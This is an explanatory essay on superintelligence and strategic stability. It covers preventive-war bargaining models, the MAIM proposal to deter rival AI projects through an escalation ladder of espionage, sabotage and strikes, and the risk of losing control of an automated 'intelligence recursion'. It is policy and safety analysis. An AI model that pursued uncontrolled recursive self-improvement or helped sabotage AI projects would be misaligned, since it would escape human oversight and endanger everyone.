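# Superintelligence and strategic stability: proposals to halt or restrict its development

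## What it means to call a technology or a treaty destabilising

Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), means artificial intelligence far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, but Barnett and Scher (2025) point out in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind openly aim to build AI that outperforms people at most cognitive tasks. A growing body of research covers what nuclear-armed states would do to one another if one of them seemed about to build superintelligence.

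The argument from strategic stability considers a superintelligence that does what its owners want, whereas the more familiar worry is that its makers would lose control of it. A state that owned such a system might be able to coerce or disarm its rivals, and a rival that saw this coming might attack while it still could. Analysts who reason this way call building superintelligence destabilising. They take the word from Cold War nuclear strategy, where it had a fairly narrow meaning. Some critics of proposals to stop AI development now say that stopping would be destabilising.

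### Why a state might fear a rival's superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower threshold than superintelligence, usually meaning AI that matches skilled humans across most cognitive tasks. Definitions vary. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, require AGI to perform most tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. They think superintelligence could follow soon after through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then do AI research faster, and so on. If this happened quickly enough, an initial lead of a few months could become an enormous gap. Rendall and colleagues call this trajectory highly uncertain, and they cite sceptics who note that even brilliant ideas still have to go through procurement and production.

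The most important gap would be a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others, including nuclear powers. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses the term "decisive military advantage" instead and sets two conditions for it. Military capability has to jump, because rivals could match a gradual improvement with projects of their own. The new system also has to break nuclear deterrence by removing a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation credibly. The paper therefore focuses on ASI rather than AGI. A state might profit from AGI mainly by spreading it through its economy, in which case being first to develop it would matter less.

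Rendall and colleagues collect suggestions for how software could undermine nuclear deterrence. It might find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers so that its owner could destroy them, or it might design a missile defence that stops every missile. They also report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could work even against a superintelligence, and that others expect spies to erase any lead. But they add that even a groundless fear of a first strike could make states quick to launch their own weapons.

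### Crisis stability and arms-race stability

Strategic stability exists when no state gains by striking first in a crisis or by racing to build arms in peacetime. The classic statement is *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by the economist Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin. They worried that weapons could push two governments into a war neither wanted. "We and the Soviets are to some extent trapped by our military technology," they wrote, as quoted by the historian Francis Gavin in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (2026).

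Suppose two states keep their bombers and missiles in the open, so that either could destroy most of the other's on the ground. This matters little in a quiet year, but in a crisis each government can see that whoever fires second will have little left to fire, and that the other government has noticed this too. Each then has a reason to strike first, because it fears being struck. Pool (1961), in *On Escalation and Deterrence*, observed that in the strategic writing of his day exposed first-strike weapons were "the villains of the piece", because the other side is tempted to attack them.

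A crisis is stable when neither side feels that pressure. Arms-race stability is the peacetime counterpart, when neither side has an incentive to enlarge or improve its nuclear force out of the same fear. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, argues that the two are one phenomenon on different timescales. A government that fears for its missiles can fire them within minutes, put them on alert within hours or days, move them within months, or build more over several years. His best example is of moving missiles. Early in 1962 the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, learned that American officials had examined a plan for a first strike during the Berlin crisis of the previous summer, and this appears to be partly why he sent missiles to Cuba.

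The remedy is second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that can survive a first strike and retaliate. Once a state has it, an enemy gains nothing by striking first, and the state itself doesn't need to launch in a hurry or build extra missiles to ensure that some survive. In RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Albert Wohlstetter argued that this kind of deterrence is not automatic and depends on what would survive an attack, not on matching the enemy's striking forces. Missile submarines were especially suitable because they were hard to find and, as Acton notes, their missiles were too inaccurate to threaten the other side's strategic forces until the last years of the Cold War. This made them of little use for a first strike. He thinks survivable forces, which governments bought on their own initiative, did more for stability than anything else, and that arms-control treaties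 played a "positive if modest role".

In the 1990 *Soviet-United States Joint Statement on Future Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Arms*, the two superpowers agreed to concentrate on removing incentives for a nuclear first strike and to give priority to highly survivable systems.

### How a shield can be destabilising

Missile defence is the standard example of a capability that is destabilising because it works. Suppose state B has 1,000 missiles and state A builds a shield that can stop 200 of them. If B launches them all, 800 get through and the shield hardly helps. But if A strikes first and destroys 800 of B's missiles on the ground, the shield can stop all 200 that B has left to retaliate with.

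The shield is therefore nearly useless against a first strike by B but would stop all of B's retaliation, so it protects A's cities only if A starts the war. A may have no plan to do so, and its engineers may have intended only defence, but B's generals can do the same calculation. It gives them a reason to launch first in a crisis, before they lose the 800, and to build another 1,000 in peacetime. Acton reports that potential adversaries of the United States still fear that precise weapons could destroy most of their nuclear forces and interceptors could "mop up" the rest.

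According to Wikipedia's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, the American defence secretary Robert McNamara warned the Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin in 1967 that missile defence could provoke an arms race and even a first strike on the country that fielded it. Kosygin rejected the reasoning. Gavin says the Soviets found it bizarre that anyone could call a defence destabilising.

In Moscow on 26 May 1972, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which each side promised not to defend its national territory against ballistic missiles. Each could keep two defensive sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with no more than 100 interceptors at either. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site each. In the treaty's preamble, the two governments said that limiting missile defence would help to curb the race in offensive arms and would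 lower the risk of nuclear war. These aims roughly correspond to arms-race stability and crisis stability. Allowing defences around silos fits the same reasoning, because interceptors there help a retaliatory force to survive, whereas interceptors over a whole country weaken the other side's retaliation. The same interceptors can therefore be stabilising or destabilising, depending on what they protect.

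The signatories did not necessarily believe all this, and a government can want a capability even when it understands that the capability is destabilising. According to Gavin, Nixon wanted nuclear superiority and did not accept the core of the stability argument, and after 1972 both countries moved into a costlier competition over the quality of their weapons. The United States spent heavily on accurate missiles suited to attacking Soviet forces. It had also promised to defend West Germany and other allies, and that promise was hard to believe from a country that fully accepted its own vulnerability.

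Gavin objects more fundamentally that strategists exaggerated how far weapons cause wars. They relied on the examples of Pearl Harbor and July 1914, and he argues that both resulted from political decisions rather than military technology. Acton replies to such critics that nobody sensible claimed otherwise, and that stability matters a lot once relations have gone badly wrong, for whatever reason. His reply seems right, but it limits any argument about AI to states that already distrust each other, which in this literature nearly always means the United States and China. A British government, by contrast, would presumably not bomb an American data centre to stop a superintelligence project. The United States and China also lack a settled definition of strategic stability. Acton reports that much Chinese writing treats balance and symmetry as part of the term's meaning, and doubts that the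 classic concept fits a relationship between unequal powers.

### Preventive and pre-emptive attack

A state attacks pre-emptively when it believes the other side will strike within hours or days. It attacks preventively when it expects the balance of power to shift against it and would rather fight now. A state considering a preventive attack may have years to decide, and its target may have no plans to attack.

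Writers on AI often blur the distinction between preemptive and preventive attacks. Katzke and Futerman discuss "preemptive" attacks on data centres and chip factories, but explain that these would have to come before the superintelligence existed. Such attacks are usually called preventive, the term Rendall and colleagues use. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Survivable forces, better early warning and a reliable hotline all reassure a state that fears an imminent strike. They do much less for a state that expects its submarines to be unable to hide in two years, because it fears that superintelligence will undermine the second-strike capability that solved the Cold War problem.

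The term "strategic stability" is now used more broadly than it once was. Acton defines it only in terms of the fear that an adversary might use nuclear weapons first in a crisis. A peacetime strike on a computing centre to stop a shift in power falls outside that definition. It is closer to what can happen when a state decides it cannot keep up in an arms race and tries to disrupt the race instead.

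The state in front could promise to leave its rival alone if the rival promised not to attack, and both would be better off than after a war. The obstacle is the commitment problem: a state that will be stronger tomorrow cannot bind itself today not to use that strength. Even if the leader is sincere, nobody can hold it to its word once it has the decisive advantage, and its next government may see things differently. The rival knows this while it still has the means to act, so a promise the leader could break without penalty does little to protect the leader from attack. (The next section sets this out as a calculation.) Rendall and colleagues mention the possibility that advanced AI could itself help states to make binding commitments, but a government deciding whether to attack before such AI exists can hardly count on it.

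### Two claims that share a word

The claim that building superintelligence is destabilising means that a state's rivals have a motive to attack in peacetime, and a motive to race, if they believe that the state's project will give it a decisive strategic advantage and that they can still stop it. The claim can hold even if the system works as intended and the state is not aggressive.

A separate claim is that a halt could be destabilising. A halt is an agreed stop to AI development beyond a stated limit, with or without an end date. The worry is breakout, in which one party leaves the agreement, or secretly breaks it, to reach the forbidden capability before the others can respond. The less time breakout takes, the more each party has to fear from the others, and the more tempting it becomes to cheat first. Schelling raised a similar worry about a disarmed world. The stability of a halt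 depends heavily on verification, the means by which parties check each other's compliance.

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was forgiving in this respect. Each side could watch the other with its own satellites and sensors, and each had promised not to interfere with the other's. Either could withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. In 1999 the United States and Russia still called the treaty "a cornerstone of strategic stability", in a statement in the *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1999). The United States gave notice in December 2001 and left in June 2002. Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* records that the United States began building a test site in Alaska a few days later. A test site was far from a defence that could stop a Russian retaliation, so leaving brought no sudden advantage. One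 of the main disagreements among analysts is whether leaving an AI halt would bring one.

Both claims rest on the premise that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive lead. Anyone who expects total dominance has to worry about both a preventive attack and a breakout, but has little reason to worry about either if the edge would be modest and temporary. The premise is therefore a problem for supporters of a race and supporters of a halt alike. Katzke and Futerman accept it and argue that it favours restraint. They describe a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to, and argue that good verification could prevent a race.

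Analysts have proposed four broad responses. The first is deterrence by sabotage, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which any state that bids for AI dominance can expect its rivals to wreck the project. The second is a negotiated halt. Barnett and Scher favour this, and want governments to build the technical and legal means of stopping dangerous AI development before they need them. The third is to build superintelligence first. Its supporters think a race is unavoidable and would rather see a state they trust win it than an adversary. The fourth is to let development continue but try to make it less frightening to rivals, by giving them credible assurances and keeping their nuclear deterrents hard to disarm.

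## Why building superintelligence might provoke an attack

Sabotage, a halt, a race and reassurance are all responses to the same reasoning, which a government could follow without wishing its rival any harm. Suppose one nuclear power, the leader, is close to building superintelligence and another, the trailing state, isn't.

The leader's system would give it leverage. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, mention new "wonder weapons", devastating cyberattacks and expertly designed influence operations as possible sources. The leader might never need to use them, because a government that expects to lose a confrontation has good reason to give way beforehand.

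Deterrence normally limits this kind of leverage between nuclear powers. Katzke and Futerman give the example of the United States, which might win an all-out war with China but won't risk one because it could lose a major city. China can therefore refuse demands that would end its independence. If superintelligence broke that deterrent, the trailing state would survive only as long as the leader let it. In the worst case, which Patell and Guest call "trampling," the leader uses its advantage to end another country's existence as a sovereign state.

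The leader could promise not to dominate other states, but Patell and Guest give two reasons for a rival to doubt it. First, the leader's good behaviour while other states can still constrain it is weak evidence of how it would behave without constraints. Penalties for breaking its word that look heavy now might also be trivial to a state that AI had made far richer. Second, a government's aims can change as dominance comes within reach, even if the same people stay in office. A rival may assume that so much power would make any government more aggressive. A government that already planned to dominate would also make the promise until it was strong enough to break it.

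The trailing state's missiles, spies and saboteurs are therefore more useful today than they will be once the leader has built superintelligence, so the trailing state has a reason to use them now.

This can happen even if the feared capability is impossible. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018), a RAND report on a series of expert workshops, Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn concluded that AI's effect on nuclear strategy depends at least as much on what adversaries believe it can do as on what it can do. It can also happen if the leading country's government doesn't run the project. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, a Go-playing program made by DeepMind, a London company owned by Google's parent. The analysts treated the private firm's achievement as an extension of American state power.

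### The case against racing on its own terms

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a decisive strategic advantage as one sufficient for complete world domination. Citing the book, Rendall and colleagues write that states have resorted to preventive war when they feared a rival was about to gain such a lead, and that the temptation would be especially strong if the rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

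The nearest historical test is the American monopoly on the atomic bomb after 1945, which the United States did not use to take over the world. Walker, in *Superintelligent takeover*, an article based on Bostrom's chapter, attributes this restraint to "quintessentially human considerations" and thinks a dominant AI system might face few such barriers. Readers discussing the same chapter online, in KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), disagreed about whether the monopoly had been decisive. One thought the United States could have achieved dominance by bombing Soviet cities and quickly building more bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. These are amateurs' comments, but they show how hard it is, even seventy years later, to tell whether a lead was decisive.

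The fullest version of the argument is *The Manhattan Trap*, which Katzke and Futerman published in December 2024. A month earlier, a commission advising the US Congress had recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. Katzke and Futerman also had in mind Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who expected states with superintelligence to "wield complete dominance over those who don't", and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

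Their reply accepts their opponents' premises for the sake of argument and tries to show that they lead to an unwelcome conclusion. The case for racing needs two premises. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, since otherwise coming second would be tolerable. The second is that states act rationally to protect their survival and understand what superintelligence would do, since otherwise nobody would be racing. But if both are true, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence and have reason to stop it. Supporters of racing can't avoid this conclusion by rejecting one of the premises, because their own case needs both.

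The risk of nuclear retaliation might deter China from attacking the United States, since retaliation would be about as bad for China as an American superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman answer that China could limit its attack. A cyberattack, a conventional strike or even a tactical nuclear weapon might destroy enough data centres and chip factories to erase the American lead, and the United States would have its own reasons not to escalate. China's official policy of never using nuclear weapons first wouldn't rule out a conventional or cyber attack, and China might consider either one safer because full-scale retaliation would be less likely.

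This answer requires the attacker to count on American restraint during a war but not in peacetime. Those expectations are not quite inconsistent, because the United States has a selfish reason to hold back while its own cities are vulnerable, and it might have no such reason once it has superintelligence. Still, the attacker would be risking its own cities on this distinction. As evidence that states might take that risk, Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the runners-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict. This evidence is weak because the players weren't risking real cities.

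A race could avoid a serious risk of war under any of three conditions, and they reject each one:

- **Rivals haven't noticed what superintelligence would mean.** In that case they aren't racing, and the United States has no reason to race either.
- **The project is secret.** Hiding it would mean hiding its electricity use, buildings, supply chains and researchers, and China would probably notice that the United States was close.
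- **Rivals expect to win.** A China that liked its own chances might not risk an attack. But then the race must be dangerously close, with nearly all AI resources going into speed, and the United States would lose the safety margin that is often given as a reason for getting ahead.

The rejection of the secrecy condition seems the most clearly justified. The reply about unaware rivals works only against people who want to race in self-defence. A government that wanted dominance for its own sake might race because its rivals were unaware, and so might one that expected them to find out in three years. Katzke and Futerman exclude the first case by assuming that states seek security and not expansion. They argue that a race with rivals that expect to win would be a bad one, which concedes that it might not start a war.

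If rivals can steal the project's research and its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system), they can keep pace at little expense, and the United States will have paid for their progress. But security good enough to prevent theft may lead them to attack instead. Cutting the computers off from outside networks and watching the staff closely would also be expensive and might put off talented researchers. Gathering everything in a few guarded places would make the project easier to destroy in one strike. Even the original Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. A new project would probably leak enough for rivals to stay fairly close, but they would have to guess whether they could still catch up.

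### Why the two states can't simply make a deal

War destroys things that both sides want, so there should always be a settlement that leaves both better off. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of Strongland, which has an 80% chance of beating Weakville. Both do better if Weakville hands over about 80% of what they would fight for without a war. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asked why rational governments sometimes fail to find such a deal.

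One of his answers is private information. Each government knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and each has reasons to bluff. Governments can hide or exaggerate much of their AI capability, because satellite images can show how many data centres an adversary has but not which algorithms are running inside. His other answer is the commitment problem, which can cause a war even when neither side is mistaken about anything.

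In his model of preventive war, two states, A and B, divide something worth 1 in every period, forever. In each period A demands a share, and B either accepts or fights. The winner of a war takes everything from then on. Both states value the next period at a fraction δ (the discount factor) of the current one, so the whole future is worth 1/(1 − δ). A is the rising state, with a chance p₁ of winning a war in the first period and a higher chance p₂ in every later period.

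B compares two payoffs, where c is its cost of war and x₂ is the share that A will demand once it is stronger:

- Fight now: (1 − p₁)/(1 − δ) − c
- Wait, at best: 1 + δ(1 − x₂)/(1 − δ)

The 1 at the start of the second line represents A offering B everything in the first period, which is the most it can offer. After that, A will demand the most that B would give up rather than fight, which is x₂ = p₂ + c(1 − δ). Substituting this in shows that B attacks if δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)². Promising B a larger share later won't prevent the war, because of the commitment problem.

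Fearon stresses that B fears the peace it will have to accept, and needn't expect A ever to attack. He gives the example of the 1991 war over Kuwait. Nobody thought Iraq would go on to invade the United States, but an Iraq that controlled the Gulf's oil could have extracted a lot from a country that depended on that oil. Likewise, the prospect of losing every future dispute to a rival with superintelligence may be enough reason for a government to attack, even if it doesn't expect an invasion.

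Both states in the model also understand each other perfectly, so openness alone wouldn't solve the problem and might make it worse. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) gives the example of Britain in 1939. The more the British government learned about Hitler's aims, the more certain it became that it couldn't satisfy him, and the more likely war became. A spy's report that a rival's AI project is further along than expected could have a similar effect.

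Powell turns the argument into a general condition. Let V be the value of the whole future and L be what the rising state will be able to secure by force in the next period. The most the rising state can credibly offer the declining state is everything now plus whatever is left over later, discounted by δ, or 1 + δ(V − L). The declining state fights if it can get more than that by fighting today. This happens when the shift in power in a single period is large compared with what the two states would save by avoiding a war. If power shifts slowly, they have time to adjust the terms gradually.

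Powell also discusses a model in which states bargain over territory that is itself a source of strength. They never fight as long as each small concession changes the balance of power only slightly. Fighting starts when one more concession, such as a mountain pass, would shift the balance abruptly. If war destroys part of what is at stake, the shift has to be fairly large to cause fighting. The speed of AI progress therefore matters even if rivals can never keep up, because in Powell's models a gradual shift in power may not cause a war.

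The historical record supports the mechanism, though less strongly than one might expect. German leaders in 1914 feared Russia's growing army, and Fearon says a Russian promise to show restraint in the Balkans would have been so obviously unenforceable that it wasn't worth proposing. But he doesn't think this fear alone caused the First World War. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, and their fear of its growth made them more willing to risk that it wouldn't.

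### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented and come from neither Fearon nor Powell. Suppose the stake is worth 1 a year and the discount factor δ is 0.9, so the whole future is worth 10. Each state has an even chance of winning a war today. If the leader completes its superintelligence, the trailing state gets nothing from next year onwards.

War now is worth 5 − c to the trailing state. Waiting is worth at most 1, and only if the leader hands over everything this year. An attack therefore pays if 5 − c > 1, which means if c is below 4. Powell's condition gives the same answer, because L and V are both 10 and the leader has nothing left to offer after the first year. (Fearon's shorter inequality doesn't work at this extreme, as it would have the leader demanding more than the whole stake.)

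Nuclear weapons change the result by raising c, the attacker's expected loss. Suppose the attacker loses 1 from the fighting itself and would lose another 30 from nuclear retaliation, three times the value of everything in dispute. If the chance of retaliation is q, then c is 1 + 30q, and attacking is worthwhile only if q is below 10%. Anyone who claims that an attack could stay limited is in effect claiming that q is small.

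A strike on data centres, unlike a war for everything, aims to stop the project and restore the previous situation. Suppose success permanently preserves an even share, worth 5 to the trailing state, while failure leaves it with 1, the same as waiting. Success is then worth 4 more than failure, so a strike with probability s of success is worthwhile if the expected losses from it are below 4s. With a 50% chance of success, those losses must be below 2. If the strike itself brings a loss of 1, the trailing state can accept only about a 3% chance of nuclear retaliation.

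The same formula applies to covert sabotage, with smaller numbers. Corrupting a training run is much less likely to end a project than bombing the building, but it is cheap, deniable and unlikely to start a war. With a 10% chance of success, sabotage is worth trying if the saboteur expects to lose less than 0.4 by it. Sabotage that only delayed the project would be worth less, and the saboteur would have to keep repeating it. MAIM, a proposed deterrence regime, depends on rivals finding sabotage worthwhile in cases where they would never risk a war.

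The example is extreme because it leaves the trailing state with nothing. In Powell's own version of the preventive-war model, war destroys a share d of whatever the states are fighting over, even after the balance has shifted. The trailing state can then keep a little, because the leader would also lose something by taking it by force. If both states are patient, the trailing state attacks only if the leader's chance of winning is about to rise by more than d/(1 − d). From even odds, that chance can rise by at most 50 percentage points, so the trailing state never gains by attacking if war would destroy more than a third of what is at stake, as a nuclear war presumably would. The example's result requires a leader that can take everything while losing almost nothing itself.

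Doubt also has a large effect. Patell and Guest observe that an adversary may be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States is on track to get one, and whether it would use it to trample others. Suppose the trailing state believes there is a probability r that all three are true, and expects to keep its even share otherwise. Waiting is then worth 5 − 4r, and war is the better choice only if c is below 4r. If the state gives each of the three a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, r is one in eight and the threshold falls from 4 to 0.5. Even for a modest conventional war, c might be higher than that.

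### The premises

Analysts who accept this reasoning can still disagree about how likely an attack is, and they do. Patell and Guest place researchers at RAND at the low end of the range and the designers of MAIM at the high end. The reasoning depends on several premises that could each turn out to be false:

- Superintelligence would let its first owner coerce or disarm a nuclear power, and the change would come too fast for the two states to adjust.
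- The trailing state believes this and can see that the leader is getting close while there is still time to act.
- It doesn't expect to catch up, whether by its own research or by theft.
- The leader has no way to bind itself, for instance by giving up part of its new strength. Fearon notes that a rising state can have good reason to do this, and that European powers which gained territory sometimes let others make matching gains.
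- An attack or an act of sabotage would stop the project, or at least delay it for long enough to matter.
- The trailing state thinks it can keep the conflict limited, or fears the leader's success even more than a nuclear war.
- Each state acts as a single rational decision-maker that puts its survival first. Powell shows that a faction in power may choose a war that is bad for the country as a whole if winning would help the faction to stay in office.

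## Deterring rivals by threatening to sabotage their projects

A government that expects its rivals to sabotage a superintelligence project may decide not to start one. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), published in March 2025, bases a national-security policy on that expectation. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which prepares data for AI developers. They named this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), echoing mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear stalemate in which an attack by either superpower would have led to its own destruction.

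They think a state should fear both a rival that controls a superintelligence and one that loses control of it, since an uncontrolled superintelligence could threaten everybody. A government therefore doesn't have to judge whether the rival's safety measures would work before deciding that the project must stop, because it is in danger either way.

Both dangers are greatest in what the paper calls an intelligence recursion, fully automated AI research that could set off an intelligence explosion. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of advances would take a year. They think a state that ran a recursion at full speed would very probably lose control of it, and that some governments might take that risk anyway if the alternative was losing to a rival.

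### A description that is also a proposal

Hendrycks and colleagues say that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, because large AI projects are so vulnerable to sabotage. No defence can currently protect a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground could take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. Rivals could sabotage the site during construction, and hackers or disloyal staff could still damage the project afterwards. A single rival might also be enough to stop a state that is bidding for dominance.

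On this view, the standoff requires only that governments recognise their position, so no treaty is needed. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* therefore treats the argument as a forecast of what great powers will do. Barnett and Scher agree that threatened sabotage may be the default, though they are unsure how likely it is, what it would look like or how stable it would be. They add that it might involve little actual sabotage, since governments might restrain their own developers to avoid provoking other countries.

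Hendrycks and his co-authors deny that they are advocating attacks. They compare themselves to Cold War analysts who described mutual assured destruction without wanting a nuclear war. The comparison is partly fair, but they do recommend making the threat and preparing the means to carry it out. In *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, published in TIME the same week as the paper, they wrote that the United States must make clear that a rival's destabilising project "will provoke retaliation", and that it should expand its cyberattack capabilities. CAIS AF, an advocacy group linked to Hendrycks's centre, then proposed deterrence to the US government as one of three pillars for its AI Action Plan.

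The advice is much easier to accept if governments are going to sabotage one another's projects anyway, as forecast, because some shared rules should make the sabotage less dangerous. If the forecast is wrong, a government that announces the threat may create a new danger.

### Preventing the capability instead of punishing its use

Mutual assured destruction (MAD) deters states from using nuclear weapons they already have, whereas mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is meant to keep any state from getting a superintelligence. Strategists call MAD deterrence by punishment, because an attacker expects retaliation. MAIM is mainly deterrence by denial, in which a state holds back because it expects its attempt to fail. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons.

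A threat of denial can be easier to believe than a threat of retaliation. A government that has just lost its cities gains little by destroying the enemy's, but sabotaging a rival's project gets a government what it wanted even after its threat has failed to deter. The saboteur can also stay anonymous. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the prospect of sabotage can deter a state whether or not it could trace the culprit.

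The possible attacks form an escalation ladder:

1. Espionage, to find out what the rival is building.
2. Covert sabotage, which makes a project fail or fall short without any obvious attack.
3. Overt cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply.
4. Physical strikes on the same targets, which Hendrycks and colleagues think are probably unnecessary.
5. Broader hostilities, such as attacks on many data centres at once or threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

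Starting with the mildest forms of sabotage gives the target a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether quiet methods are enough. The most severe steps are closer to punishment, because they threaten the rival's other assets as well as its superintelligence project.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) credits MAIM with slowing both sides down, whereas a race would speed them up. But it warns that better surveillance and security could make covert sabotage and cyberattacks ineffective. Deterrence would then depend on threats of missile strikes, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable.

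### Where an American "Manhattan Project" might lead

Hendrycks and colleagues offer MAIM as an alternative to the crash programme that a commission had recommended to Congress a few months earlier. They picture the programme as a desert compound that satellites could easily spot. Many of its researchers would have to be Chinese nationals, because American AI companies employ so many of them.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, the outcome of a US project to build superintelligence depends on whether it outpaces China, whether rivals "maim" it (the paper's word for disabling sabotage), whether the United States keeps control of the recursion (AI improving AI), and whether the recursion produces a superintelligence or some decisive new weapon. The United States needs all four to go its way to gain the dominance it wants. If, for illustration, each had an independent 70% chance of doing so, the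 project would succeed about 24% of the time.

In one scenario that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, an American superintelligence project gets ahead, nobody sabotages it and the Americans keep control, but it does not produce superintelligence. The balance of power hardly changes, yet Beijing still condemns the bid for dominance as a severe escalation. Hendrycks and colleagues call extreme escalation the typical outcome of such a project and "omnicide", the death of everyone, the worst foreseeable one. The first judgement assumes that China would understand the stakes and be willing to act on them, which several critics doubt.

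### Which projects would count as destabilising

The paper doesn't define exactly which projects are destabilising. The clearest case is a bid for a "strategic monopoly", meaning power that overturns the nuclear balance and leaves rivals at one state's mercy. The paper distinguishes this from "subnuclear dominance", which would let a state subdue its adversaries while their nuclear deterrents still worked. It says that superpowers won't accept a large disadvantage in AI, but it doesn't settle whether subnuclear dominance would justify sabotage.

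In an appendix, *Superintelligence Strategy* lists three capabilities that should guide policy, which are highly sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. The last matters most for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Hendrycks and Khoja later confirmed that MAIM should deter an intelligence recursion, and wrote that sabotage would "clearly be warranted" if a rival state had a huge fleet of AI systems engineering the next generation on their own.

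Under MAIM, companies could still run AI services for the public and use AI to assist human researchers. Governments could still automate their economies, build military drones and use AI in command and control, provided that humans approved any severe or escalatory attacks. Hendrycks and colleagues place MAIM between unrestricted acceleration and a pause, and say that their measures "do not halt but stabilize progress".

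Even the bar on recursion would be temporary. Once relations had improved, the proposal would allow a slow recursion supervised by several states, with an agreement to share the benefits. The acceptable risk would be close to the limit that the physicist Arthur Compton set for the first atomic test, a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere.

### Keeping the standoff stable

The greatest short-term danger is that a government will mistake limited sabotage for the start of a war. Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to discuss the escalation ladder beforehand, so that each knows what the other is prepared to do and why. They also want states to improve their cyber capabilities so that they have less need for missiles, and to build large data centres far from cities in case a rival attacks them with missiles.

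"Superintelligence Strategy" also proposes inspections. A state could threaten sabotage to demand access to a rival's data centres, and would then rely less on guesses from espionage. Rivals could spare data centres that only run consumer services. AI systems might eventually do the inspecting, by examining code on site and reporting only whether the facility complies, which would protect commercial and military secrets. The paper describes AI inspection as speculative. It also mentions joint off-switches, which would let several states shut down a project together.

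They propose understandings against fortifying data centres, citing the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty as a case of two powers agreeing to stay vulnerable. They also advise against making AI companies secure against the most capable foreign intelligence services, arguing that the effort could take years, drive away foreign researchers and make escalation more likely. They recommend that companies aim instead to keep out terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders.

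Security analysts' advice to leave a country's most valuable technology within reach of Chinese spies is consistent with their aims, though it sounds odd. Katzke and Futerman observed that a racing state loses its lead if its security is poor, but good security invites attack. This is less of a problem under MAIM because states have given up trying to be the only one with advanced AI.

Deterrence works only on governments that have something to lose and will act to protect it. It won't stop terrorists, so the second pillar, nonproliferation, is meant to keep dangerous AI away from them. Governments would license and track advanced chips much as they track enriched uranium. Developers would guard the weights of their most dangerous models, screen customers, and block requests for help with weapons. Chip controls also support MAIM, because a standoff is harder to manage if reckless regimes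 can join it.

Competitiveness, the third pillar, is meant to give great powers other ways to compete, such as making chips and drones. It also addresses the dependence of the United States and its allies on Taiwan for high-end AI chips. A Chinese invasion could cut off the supply and give China a decisive advantage in AI.

The pillars look less compatible from Beijing's point of view. The TIME article calls MAIM a framework "designed to maintain strategic advantage" and recommends it alongside stronger controls on chip exports. A Chinese official could reasonably ask whether it is meant to preserve a balance of power or an American lead. The answer matters because a state that expects to fall steadily behind has less reason to be patient.

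### What deterrence would require

The most systematic criticism from someone who shares the authors' concern is MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), which David Abecassis wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in April 2025. He agrees that states won't sit idly by while a rival builds superintelligence. Drawing on the political scientist Michael Mazarr's work on deterrence, he lists seven conditions that a stable regime has to meet:

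1. The target can't do what the deterrer fears without crossing a red line.
2. The deterrer can monitor that line.
3. The deterrer can communicate it clearly.
4. The deterrer is credibly able to carry out the threat.
5. The deterrer is credibly willing to carry it out.
6. The threatened cost outweighs what the target hopes to gain.
7. The target responds to costs and benefits.

Abecassis thinks the red line is the weakest part of MAIM. A recursion is roughly the last point at which anyone could react, and AI that writes software for people may be only a short step from AI that does research without them. A developer could take that step in increments too small to justify an attack. A model trained to be better at programming will probably also be better at AI research, even if no one intends it, and developers can keep improving a model after its training ends. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence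 Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* is also about the difficulty of seeing what a rival is doing.

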